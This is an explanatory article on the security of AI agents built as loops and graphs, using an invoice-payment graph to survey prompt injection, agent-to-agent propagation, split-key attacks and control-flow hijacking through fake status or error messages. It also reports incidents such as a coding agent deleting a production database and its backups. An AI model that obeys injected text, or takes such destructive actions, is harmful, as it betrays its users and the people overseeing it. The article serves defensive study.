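# Security of AI agents that run as graphs and loops

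## How agents run as graphs and loops

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model choose actions, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending a payment, on behalf of a user. Most agents call the model many times during a task. The software around the model determines what text each call receives, what happens to the answer and which call comes next. Developers usually write this software as a loop, which repeats until the model outputs no further actions, or as a graph, in which links connect separate steps. Both designs raise security problems that a single question to a chatbot does not, because text that enters at one step can influence an action many steps later.

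### From one call to a loop

In a single model call, the program sends the model a block of text called the context, which contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and perhaps some documents. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The call changes nothing outside the conversation, so if a hostile document misleads the model, the result is one bad answer, which a person may still catch.

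In an agentic loop, a program carries out the actions a model requests. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the loop behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The program sends the model a request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with text, tool calls, or both. The program runs the tools, adds their results to the context and calls the model again; each round trip is a turn. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. In Anthropic's example, a request to fix failing tests takes four turns: the agent runs the tests and finds three failures, opens two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports success in text. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes almost the same loop, except that the model can also hand the work to another agent, and the loop continues with that agent.

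The model therefore decides when the work is finished. A developer can add a bound, which is a limit on turns, time, retries, tokens or money that stops the run whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's kit sets no bound on turns or spending by default. The context also grows because it does not reset between turns. A web page that the agent opened on turn 3 is normally still in the context on turn 30. When space runs short, the program replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Auth0, which sells login software, says in its guide *Agentic Loops and Agent Graphs* that every tool call is another chance for an attacker's text to enter the context.

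### From a loop to a graph

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, is a common tool for building agents as graphs. In LangChain's *Graph API*, a graph has nodes, edges and state. A node is a function that reads the state, does one step of work and returns updates. It may call a model, run a tool or contain a whole agent. An edge is a link that carries data or control from one node to another. The shared state is the set of stored fields that several nodes can read and write. The agentic loop is itself a small graph. LangChain's *Workflows and agents* builds it from two nodes, one that calls the model and one that runs the tools, with an edge from the tools back to the model.

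A larger graph will serve as the running example from here on. A company receives invoices from its suppliers. A Reader opens each invoice, an Analyst extracts the amount and the bank account, a Checker sends doubtful cases back to the Analyst, and a Payer pays once a person has approved. In LangGraph style, without the import lines and the three functions that call a model, the program looks like this:

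```python
class Invoice(TypedDict):
    text: str                                  # a new write replaces the old value
    amount: float
    account: str
    verdict: str
    notes: Annotated[list[str], operator.add]  # reducer: new notes join the old ones
    paid: bool

def route(state):                              # router
    return "payer" if state["verdict"] == "clear" else "analyst"

def payer(state):
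    approved = interrupt({"amount": state["amount"],
                          "account": state["account"]})   # wait for a person
    if approved:
        bank.pay(state["account"], state["amount"])
    return {"paid": approved}

g = StateGraph(Invoice)
g.add_node("reader", reader)
g.add_node("analyst", analyst)
g.add_node("checker", checker)
g.add_node("payer", payer)
g.add_edge(START, "reader")
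g.add_edge("reader", "analyst")
g.add_edge("analyst", "checker")
g.add_conditional_edges("checker", route, ["analyst", "payer"])
g.add_edge("payer", END)
app = g.compile(checkpointer=saver)
```

The class at the top declares the shared state. Each field has a reducer, the rule that merges a new write with what the field already holds. LangGraph overwrites by default, so when the Analyst works on an invoice a second time, the new `amount` replaces the old one. The reducer for `notes` appends, so the Checker's earlier objections stay visible. A badly chosen reducer can lose a write when two nodes run at once. The `route` function is the router, the node or condition that selects which node runs next. It is ordinary code, but it acts on `verdict`, a field that a model filled in.

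| Node | Reads | Writes | Can do outside the graph |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reader (model) | Invoices that arrive by email | `text` | Open attachments |
| Analyst (model) | `text`, `notes` | `amount`, `account` | Nothing |
| Checker (model) | `text`, `amount`, `account` | `verdict`, `notes` | Look up the supplier register, without changing it |
| Payer (ordinary code) | `amount`, `account` | `paid` | Pay from the company's bank account, after a person approves |

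The payment is the sink of this graph, meaning an action whose effect leaves the system or is hard to undo. LangGraph does not enforce the division of labour in the table. It lets a node write to any field of the state, including fields outside its declared input. The limits depend on how the developer wrote each function, so a careless edit to the Reader could let it fill in `verdict`.

The last line of the program attaches a store for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the shared state from which a run can resume. LangGraph runs in rounds, or super-steps, and saves a checkpoint after each one. Nodes scheduled for the same round run in parallel. LangChain counts four checkpoints for a graph of two nodes in sequence: an empty one, one with the user's input and one after each node. By the same count, a clean run of the invoice graph leaves six, and every return from the Checker to the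 Analyst adds two. Human approval depends on this store because the person may answer hours later, and the program needs a saved state to resume from. LangChain lists approval before a critical action among the most common reasons to pause a graph. When the answer arrives, LangGraph runs the Payer again from its first line, which is why the payment comes after the pause in the code.

Researchers who analyse such programs formalise this picture. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the steps as a set V and the edges as E ⊆ V × V × Δ, where Δ lists six kinds of edge: data, control, conditional, tool, handoff and subflow. It also defines Σ, the set of shared fields, each with its reducer. The notation fits LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and visual editors such as Flowise equally well, so a fault found in one framework often has a close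 equivalent in another.

### Who chooses the next step

The developer fixes all the invoice graph's nodes, and the paths between them, before the run starts. The Checker's model can use `verdict` to influence the route, but only between the two destinations listed in the code. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft recommends this design when the steps and their order are known ahead of time, as in customer onboarding with a compliance check, and calls free choice by the model a liability in such cases. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that organises the work purely through free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

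Other systems leave the choice to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and collects their results. The developer still writes the specialist agents, but a model decides at run time which of them works next and on what. An orchestrator handling invoices might call the Checker twice for one supplier and skip it for another whose invoice looked routine. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a version in which a manager calls specialists as tools and remains responsible for the final answer. It contrasts this with a handoff, in which the specialist takes control of the conversation. LangGraph also lets an orchestrator start one worker per item when the number of items is not known before the run. All the workers write to the same field of the shared state.

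A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or gives work to. When agents start subagents, the graph gains nodes during the run, so a diagram drawn beforehand can't show the run's shape. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that Claude decides on its own when to start subagents and how many to start, and that it can use a built-in general-purpose subagent even if the developer has defined none. The new agent normally begins without the parent's conversation. It receives its own system prompt, a task description from the parent, the project's instruction file and every tool available to subagents, unless the developer narrows the set of tools. Only its final message returns to the parent. Subagents can start further subagents, by default up to three layers deep and 20 at a time, so one request can grow into what Anthropic calls "a tree of agents".

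Real products mix these designs. A fixed graph may contain an orchestrator node that may start subagents. The distinction is still useful for security because a reviewer can use it to judge how much of the system is visible before it runs.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A prompt injection is text that a model reads as part of its material but obeys as an instruction, against the user's wishes. For example, a supplier could use white letters on a white page to instruct the model to report a different bank account, and an accountant would not see them. The supplier doesn't need access to the company's system, because the Reader fetches the text as part of its job.

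The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison misleads defenders. A developer can fix an SQL injection vulnerability with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input to the database in a form it never interprets as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and input, because it receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

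Developers wrap each part of the context in markers that label it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train models to give tool output less authority than the user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful but not a hard security boundary.

An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggests why. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's own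 reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text, so style outweighed the label. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

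Not every injection works. When Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed it in 0–2% of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b in 26%. They attribute much of this resistance to models having memorised familiar attacks, and they cite earlier studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks reached success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying.

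The harm a successful injection can do depends on the authority of the program it deceives. Security engineers call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. The supplier cannot draw on the company's bank account, but the Payer can, and it uses whatever `amount` and `account` the Analyst wrote. Classical cases have a fix, but David C regards a language model as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the harm with safeguards that do not rely on a model. Where a model controls tools, he advises them to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do. The Analyst has no tools, but its output still determines the payment, so a review of only each node's own tools would miss the danger.

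### Where harm comes from

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by whether their access is outside the system, at its input, or inside its components. A slightly different division is more practical for agents that run as graphs and loops because it also covers accidents.

Some harm comes from outsiders who control content the agent reads. They can attack without an account or password if they can place text where the agent will find it. For the invoice graph, an email address is enough. Injection is their best-known method, but false data can also work. An invoice with a fraudulent account number contains no instructions to the model, so a defence that looks only for instructions would let it through.

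Other outsiders can reach the server. The software that runs a graph is often a web service with an interface for starting runs and a database of checkpoints. An attacker who finds a flaw in it may not need to deceive a model. Kim and colleagues list remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own programs on the machine, among the flaws that have already given intruders access to agent systems. An intruder who could alter a stored checkpoint of the invoice graph could change `account` after the Checker has approved it.

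The remaining kind of harm can occur without an attacker. Chen and colleagues recount how the coding agent Devin looped for more than a day on a deployment task it could not complete. In another case, a Cursor coding agent trying to resolve a configuration error wiped a company's production database and all known backups within seconds. The agent's credential had too many permissions, and no step required a person to confirm the deletion. In a third case, a company received a bill of $47,000 for a run that should have cost less than $50, because a verifying step always sent the work back to an analysing step. The invoice graph has the same kind of backward edge, from Checker to Analyst, and would loop in the same way if the router never chose the Payer, until some limit stopped it. An outsider can also deliberately cause such a fault, for instance by submitting an invoice that the Checker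 will always find doubtful.

### Does a graph make an agent safer?

Untrusted text has more places to enter a system with more nodes and more turns. Kim and colleagues describe a simple chatbot as having only one path of attack, from the user's input to the model's output. A system of several agents adds shared memory, tools and the outside environment as targets, and attacks can also travel through the connections between components. Kim and colleagues also expect attackers to redirect an agent more easily as its workflow becomes more flexible. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent where they can, because splitting the work early creates more prompts and more places that need approval without necessarily improving the result.

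But the alternative to a graph is often a single agent that has every tool. If that agent could both open the mail and pay the bills, obeying one hidden instruction would be enough to send money out of the company. In the invoice graph, the node that opens the mail has no access to the bank, no edge runs from the Reader to the Payer, and no model can bypass the person's approval. Subagents can provide some of the same protection. Anthropic gives the example of a document reviewer that cannot modify the files it reviews because it has only reading and searching tools.

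Risk therefore depends less on the number of nodes than on which nodes read untrusted text and what authority their output can reach. A fixed graph makes this easier to check than an orchestrator or a tree of subagents does, because a reviewer can trace the paths before anything runs. But the graph fixes only the order of the steps and does not control the content that moves between them. If the Analyst writes an attacker's account number into the shared state, that number still reaches the Payer along the edges the developer defined.

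## Injected instructions that pass from node to node

An injected instruction propagates when it, or its effect, passes from one node or agent to the next. Attackers need this when the node that reads their text lacks the authority they want. In the invoice graph, a supplier who deceives the Reader gains nothing unless the Reader's output changes what later nodes do.

### What counts as propagation

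An attack propagates when a node reads the attacker's text, passes on the instruction or something it caused through a message or a write to the shared state, and a later node acts differently because of it. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) applies a similar test to multi-agent systems, counting an attack as successful only when the attacker's content produces the intended effect after several hops. In its chain layout, the text enters at the first of seven agents, and only the last can carry out the attack.

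A one-step injection causes its harm at the node that reads it, without involving a later node. For example, if the Reader had an email tool, it could follow a hidden instruction to forward company files.

The instruction itself may not reach later nodes. If the Analyst obeys a hidden sentence and writes the attacker's bank account number into `account`, the Payer receives only a plausible number.

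Accidental errors can spread along the same edges. If the Reader misreads a digit, the Analyst extracts the wrong amount and the Payer pays it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measures how unsupported claims spread with a reproduction number, the average number of further agents to which one agent passes a claim. A claim tends to spread if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Without a defence, the number was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have many links.

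Unlike an injected instruction, an honest error has no attacker behind it who will try again with better wording. In principle, a developer can tell the two apart by rerunning the task several times without the suspicious text. An honest error may remain, but the effect of an injection should disappear. Some experiments combine the two. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants an error in one agent's standing instructions and tracks how it spreads in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and other frameworks, so what begins as an attack may continue as ordinary repetition. Checking the account number against the supplier register can catch a wrong number from either cause.

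### Three channels in the invoice graph

Injected instructions can pass between agents in direct messages. Suppose the company replaces the fixed graph with an orchestrator that starts the Reader as a subagent and receives only its final message. A hidden sentence in the invoice can affect the orchestrator only if the Reader repeats it or acts on it. If the Reader reports just an amount and an account number, the sentence doesn't reach the orchestrator. But a hostile request that does get through comes from another agent, which may make the orchestrator more likely to comply. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier work in which models complied with malicious requests from a peer agent although they resisted the identical injection when it came directly.

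**Shared state.** In the original graph, the Reader copies the invoice into `text`. A faithful copy includes the hidden sentence, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the Reader. The Analyst and the Checker both read `text`, so the attacker can use it to instruct the Analyst to report a different account and the Checker to return a clear verdict. Changing `verdict` also changes which node runs next, which is a form of control-flow hijacking. If both models obey, the run reaches the Payer. The person who approves the payment sees only the amount and the account, because the code passes nothing else to the pause.

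The Checker may instead notice the strange sentence and quote it in its objection. The reducer appends the quotation to `notes`, the router sends the case back, and the Analyst reads the attacker's words again, this time in a note from the Checker. Cleaning `text` no longer helps, because `notes` keeps everything that any node has written there. The Analyst sees the sentence again each time the case returns, and every later checkpoint contains it, so a run that is resumed later still has it.

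*AgentSys* (2026) calls persistence a critical aspect of injection through fetched material. The developer of the invoice graph could reduce it by limiting the Checker to a few fixed codes, such as "account mismatch", so that it cannot quote injected text. But the Analyst would then lose the detail that made the notes useful. Taint tracking, which labels untrusted text and everything derived from it, is a more general defense.

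### Prompt Infection

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) was an early demonstration of injected instructions spreading between agents. Lee and Tiwari built pipelines in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents, such as a strategist, a summariser and an editor, refined the result. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested 360 pairs of a user instruction and an attack phrase for scams, manipulated content and links to malware. They counted an attack as successful if the last agent produced the malicious output without revealing the injected prompt.

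Lee and Tiwari's attack prompt made an agent abandon its task, assigned work to agents according to their roles, carried a note in which stolen data could accumulate, and made each agent repeat the whole prompt in its output. Lee and Tiwari describe the result as a collapse of the pipeline. Normally each agent applies its own function (f₁, f₂ and so on) to the previous agent's output, but after infection every agent runs the attacker's function.

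The researchers measured the effect of the copying by comparing this prompt with a simpler one that told the first agent to pass a command to the second. They also varied how much of the message history the agents could see. With full histories, every agent saw all earlier messages, including the original injection. With partial histories, an agent saw only part of what its predecessors had written, so the chain broke if a single agent failed to pass on the prompt.

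With full histories, copying raised the success rate by about 14% for GPT-4o and by 209% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Partial histories lowered the success of the copying prompt by about 20%. They lowered the success of the non-copying prompt much more, and it rarely compromised more than two agents.

Data theft was an exception in pipelines of more than three agents, where the non-copying prompt did better by an average of 8.48%. With full histories and exactly three agents, the copying prompt still did better. The theft required at least three compromised agents: one to read the poisoned document, one to fetch records from a file, and one to write code that sent them out. Lee and Tiwari suggest that the agents had more chances to make a mistake when they had to reproduce a long prompt while also collecting and moving data.

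GPT-4o was better at recognising the attack. It ignored the copying prompt in 66% of the failed attacks against it, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-3.5 Turbo withstood the attack more often overall, partly because it often made errors such as garbling the prompt or taking no action. Once compromised, GPT-4o carried out the malicious tasks more accurately. A node's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm follows when it fails to refuse.

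The researchers also released one infected agent into a simulated town where agents talked in random pairs. All 10 agents in the smallest town were infected by turn 4.7 on average, and all 20 in the next larger town by turn 6.3. The infection spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained. The spread depended on memory, because each agent recalled only three memories at a time, ranked partly by an importance score from the model. GPT-4o gave the infected prompt a score of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out. When the researchers added text aimed at the scoring model, the score rose to 10 and the infection spread.

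#### Tagging and what later work found

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM Tagging, in which the program puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can tell it from a user's request. Alone, it reduced attack success by only 5%. This fits the later finding by Ye and colleagues that the style of a passage can outweigh its role label. Combinations did much better:

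| Defence | Attack success rate |
| :- | -: |
| Marking: a special symbol distinguishes agent text from user text | 76% |
| Marking with tagging | 0% |
| A standing instruction never to modify the user's instructions, with tagging | 3% |
| The user's instructions repeated around each agent's reply, with tagging | 16% |

The 76% shows how fragile such results are. Marking alone had stopped every attack until the researchers reformatted their prompt to neutralise the symbol. They wrote all the attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated prompts can defeat defences like this.

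Later studies confirmed that agents can infect each other, but found large differences between models. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six coding agents on a shared project for 30 turns each. They gave one agent a system prompt that promoted an ideology, and restricted that agent to messaging the others. Another model had improved this prompt over many generations by keeping the versions that spread best. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

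An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Less harmful causes, such as whale welfare, spread more widely. Resistance to the ideology did not guarantee resistance to other kinds of message. In a separate experiment, which used pairs of agents and instructions to perform a concrete action, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers planted the instructions in its own configuration file.

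Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped the spread in that paired experiment, even when the researchers evolved new prompts against it. The warning may have worked better than a tag because it describes what an attack looks like, whereas a tag only identifies the sender. Nobody has shown that the warning would stop an injected instruction that is not designed to spread, such as one that only changes an account number.

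*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) finds that orchestrating several agents increases the risk from injected instructions and reverses some safety trends seen in single agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that 31.2% of attacks succeeded across fourteen attack routes in a six-agent system before defences were added. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies self-copying attacks that spread between separate assistants that never message each other.

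### The arithmetic of hops

If each node that receives an injected instruction passes it on with the same probability p, independently of the other nodes, the instruction survives n hops with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.8 and four hops, this is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so the chain loses the instruction more often than it delivers it, even though each node that receives it passes it on 80% of the time.

In shared state, several nodes can read the same poisoned field without relying on each other to pass it on. If each of n nodes independently follows the injected instruction with probability q, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.2 and four nodes, this is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. Four fairly resistant nodes that read one field can therefore be more likely to produce a failure than four highly susceptible nodes in a row.

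An attacker may need more than one node to obey, however. In the invoice graph, two models read `text`. At q = 0.2, at least one obeys 36% of the time, and both obey 4% of the time. If the fraud requires the Analyst to write the false account and the Checker to clear it because it obeys the injected instruction, the relevant figure is 4%. The real risk would be higher, since the Checker might also clear the invoice by mistake.

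Independence is a weak assumption because nodes often run the same model, so wording that fools one is likely to fool the next. In the extreme case where all nodes react identically, the four-hop chain delivers the instruction 80% of the time instead of 41%, and the chance that at least one of the four readers obeys falls from 59% to 20%. When nodes run similar models, the formula therefore overstates both the protection from a long chain and the danger of having many readers.

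The chance that an injected instruction succeeds also changes as it moves through the graph. A summarising node may drop the instruction, or restate it in words that the next node trusts more. Loops give the instruction more chances to work. If the Analyst reads a poisoned note on three passes and obeys with probability 0.2 each time, it obeys at least once in 49% of runs, although a later pass may overwrite the bad value. An attacker who can send many invoices can also try different wordings and keep the one that works.

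### Where the text enters a loop

In an agentic loop, the same model reads every tool result, but the attacker's text can appear on different turns. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured the effect of the turn in a single LangGraph agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The study has 460 trials and 20 office tasks, each solvable with a sequence of three tools. Rashidi injected an instruction into the result of one of the first five tool calls and counted the attack as successful when the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool that takes an action.

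GPT-4o-mini produced these results, with 20 trials per row:

| Position of the injection | Trials in which the agent reached it | Obeyed, of those that reached it | Attack success rate |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| First tool call | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The attack success rate is the probability that the agent reaches the injected text multiplied by the probability that it then obeys it. This is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 for the first position and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 for the second. Most of the decline comes from the lower probability of reaching the text, because the agent often finished its task before it opened the poisoned source. The zeros at the bottom largely result from the experiment's design, since no task needed a fourth or fifth tool.

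Agents also seemed to obey less often when they encountered the injected instruction later. Rashidi suggests that earlier, harmless results had given them a firmer idea of the task. But the counts of seven and four are too small to establish this, and the longer tasks may have differed in other ways.

Changing the turn limit made almost no difference. With limits of three, five and seven turns, attacks at the first position succeeded in 60%, 60% and 65% of trials, and the rates at the second and third positions did not change. The agents had usually either obeyed the injected instruction or finished before they reached the limit. A turn limit helps prevent endless loops, but it does not protect against an instruction that arrives early.

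Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0% at every position. At the first position, it called no tools in 9 of 20 trials, so it never saw the injected instructions. In the other 11, it called a tool but did not follow the instructions. If a deployment forced it to use its tools, it would also see the injected text in those nine cases, and the study does not show how it would then behave.

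Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool result, because 12 of GPT-4o-mini's 18 failures occurred there. An attacker who knew of this defence could instead inject instructions into the second result, where injections succeeded in three of the four file-handling tasks. Depth gives less protection in a fixed graph. The invoice graph always sends the supplier's text to the Analyst, so the only remaining protection is the Analyst's resistance to injected instructions.

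### Attacks in two parts

An attacker can also split an injection into two parts that each look harmless on their own. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies a client agent that divides a user's request into segments and sends each to a specialised remote agent. One part of the injection, the key, is a string in the request. The other is a template hidden in the instructions of one remote agent, perhaps one that an outside company supplies. The attack works only if the segment with the key reaches the agent with the template.

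The request is split into segments s₁ to s_S, and the router sends each segment s_i to an agent a_i. The attack's two parts, the key k and the template, meet when a segment containing the key reaches the compromised agent a*, that is, when k ∈ s_j and a_j = a* for some j. The researchers approximate the attack success rate as P(route) × P(template), where P(route) is the probability that the parts meet and P(template) is the probability that the template works once they do. A filter that inspects each message separately can miss the attack because the harmful combination exists only inside the compromised agent.

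They tested star, chain and directed acyclic graph (DAG) layouts, the last being a graph whose edges never lead back to an earlier node. Their method chose which segment carried the key, where the template stood in the agent's prompt, and how strongly the key influenced routing. With three small open models, Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, the results across layouts were:

| Model | Mean before optimisation | Mean after | Range after |
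| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Gemma-2B | 23% | 60% | 40–100% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 60% | 40–100% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 33% | 65% | 30–100% |

No layout was consistently the weakest before optimisation. In a further test with newer models, increasing the key's influence on routing from 0 to 0.8 raised the success rate from 22% to 73% with GPT-5-mini and from 19% to 69% with Llama-4-Scout. Either part alone triggered the behaviour in at most 5% of cases with these two models, but with the small models the template alone was sometimes enough.

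Ordinary restrictions helped only a little. Against a baseline of 73%, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with a list of permitted tools and 58% of the time when each agent received only its own segment. The second measure could do little because the compromised agent's own segment contains the key.

These figures show a possible weakness, but they are poor estimates of how often an attack would succeed in practice. The router was a formula with an adjustable bias, and a real attacker would have to find wording that influenced a real router as strongly. The attacker also needed control over both the user's request and a remote agent. An attack counted as successful if a marker string appeared in the output, which is easier to verify than actual harm but less informative.

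### The shape of the graph

A graph's layout determines how many nodes an instruction can reach directly. In the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the infected agent could message all five other agents in one version but only one in another, so the ideology had to pass through that recipient to reach the rest. Adoption was much lower in the second version because the message usually failed to spread beyond the first recipient. The difference between full and partial histories in Prompt Infection also suggests that an instruction spreads less when it reaches fewer nodes directly.

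But layout also determines how much of a task each node can see, and this can reverse the ranking. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to GPT-4o as a single agent and in three layouts of specialised agents. In the star, a central orchestrator passed small instructions to specialists. In the chain, each agent received the previous agent's output, and in the mesh, agents talked to each other without a coordinator. The table shows how often the system completed the harmful task:

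| Type of task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Web browsing (100 requests) | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Writing code (160 requests) | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Using a desktop (44 requests) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

On browsing tasks, the star was the riskiest layout, probably because each specialist was given a harmless-looking click or page visit without its purpose. Agents in the mesh could see the whole goal and refuse it. On coding tasks, the chain was the riskiest. The researchers think this is because the request passed through design, coding, review and testing in order, so it looked like a normal specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop figures rest on few cases, with a gap of five requests between the single agent and the chain.

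The attacker in this study was the user, and the researchers did not test injection through documents, so their results cannot show which layouts best resist an invoice containing injected instructions. The mechanism is still relevant to how injections spread between nodes, because a node that sees only a fragment has less evidence that something is wrong. Showing every node the full history would provide that evidence but also expose each node to the injected text. Sharing all memory between the coding agents raised harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star layout and lowered them from 20.6% to 15% in the mesh layout.

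In some cases, the model mattered more than the arrangement of roles. In every arrangement, GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks and at most 3% of the browsing tasks.

### Why the measured rates differ

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026), a small study from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that injected instructions spread little between agents. It used a group chat in AutoGen, an open-source framework, with three agents running an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a fourth participant that relayed human input. One agent held a secret. Injected requests to reveal it mostly failed, and the one time the agent did reveal it, the other two did not repeat it. Attempts to make agents break other rules, such as a ban on using numbers, succeeded 0–40% of the time.

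The researchers ran each test three to five times, so this is weak evidence of safety. The secret test also differed from Prompt Infection in that the injected request was for a disclosure and gave the other agents no reason to repeat what they received. In another setup, where a root agent delegated to specialists, a single request for a secret failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. If the attempts were independent, a success chance of about 6% per attempt would explain both results.

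Results vary between studies partly because the attacks start from different points. Lee and Tiwari placed the attacker's text in material that an agent read, as a fraudulent supplier would, and so did Rashidi. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave the first agent a hostile system prompt, and Arif and colleagues assumed that a remote agent was already compromised, so the rates in these two studies do not reflect the difficulty of gaining that access. Both groups also optimised their attacks, whereas Qiao and colleagues adapted a handful of known prompts.

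The tested models span several generations, and much of the strongest evidence for propagation comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted many of the later attacks, but GPT-5.4's mixed record shows that using a newer model is not enough by itself. Hagag and colleagues conclude that developers should test each deployment separately. For the invoice graph, developers could put harmless instructions that name a dummy account as the target into sample invoices and count how often that account reaches the Payer.

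## Attacks that change which node runs next

In control-flow hijacking, outside content alters the status reports, errors or state fields that a router or orchestrator uses to choose the next node. This changes the run's path, whereas injected instructions often travel along edges that the run would have followed anyway. The attacker may want to make the run include a powerful node, such as one that executes code, or skip a checking node.

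### Data and coordination metadata

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish the data that agents exchange from the metadata that coordinates them. Data is the content of the work, and metadata includes status reports, error messages and progress updates. In the invoice graph, `text`, `amount` and `account` are data, while `verdict` is metadata because the router acts on it. A model receives both as text, so an attacker can write data that looks like metadata.

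If an orchestrator decides which of the four invoice agents runs next, a false notice in a supplier's PDF can make it skip the Checker. The notice states that the register check has already passed. The Reader faithfully includes the notice in its summary, and the orchestrator treats it as a status report and runs the Payer next. A person must still approve the payment but may assume that the check took place.

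The fixed graph is harder to hijack because every path to the Payer goes through the Checker. The attacker needs `verdict` to hold "clear" when the router reads it, and could manipulate the Checker into setting that value. A careless edit that let the Reader set `verdict` could give the attacker another way to do this, because LangGraph keeps the old value if a later node doesn't return a new one. If the Checker's register lookup failed and the Checker returned only a note, the router would act on the Reader's value. The developer can prevent this by resetting `verdict` before each check.

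Reports of completed work are also metadata. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for more disk space and an orchestrator gave the whole job to one subagent. The subagent ran a cleaning script that contained hidden destructive commands. The script reported 476 MB recovered, and the orchestrator accepted the subagent's completion report without having it verified.

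### A changed remainder of the action trace

Triedman and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C), where A = {A₁, …, Aₙ} is the set of agents and C is the set of connections between them. A run produces an action trace, which lists the agents' actions in order, together with the outputs that led from each action to the next. An attack is a document d′ that replaces the rest of the trace, from the moment an agent processes it, with actions the attacker has specified. For the version of the invoice system with an orchestrator, leaving out the orchestrator's own turns, the two traces are:

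- normal: Reader(d) → Analyst → Checker → Payer
- hijacked: Reader(d′) → Analyst → Payer

The new remainder of the trace can also include an agent that the task never needed, but the graph's layout limits which traces are possible. An orchestrator is usually connected to every agent and can call any of them next. In the fixed invoice graph, however, every trace that ends in a payment must include the Checker.

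### Tests on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

The attack that Triedman and colleagues tested uses a fake error message. A user asks the system to open a web page or file, which contains text imitating an access error. The text is written to suggest that the material will open only if the system runs it as a program. The agent that opened it reports the error, and the orchestrator, which is designed partly to work around errors, passes the file to an agent that can execute code. Running the code gives the attacker remote control of the machine.

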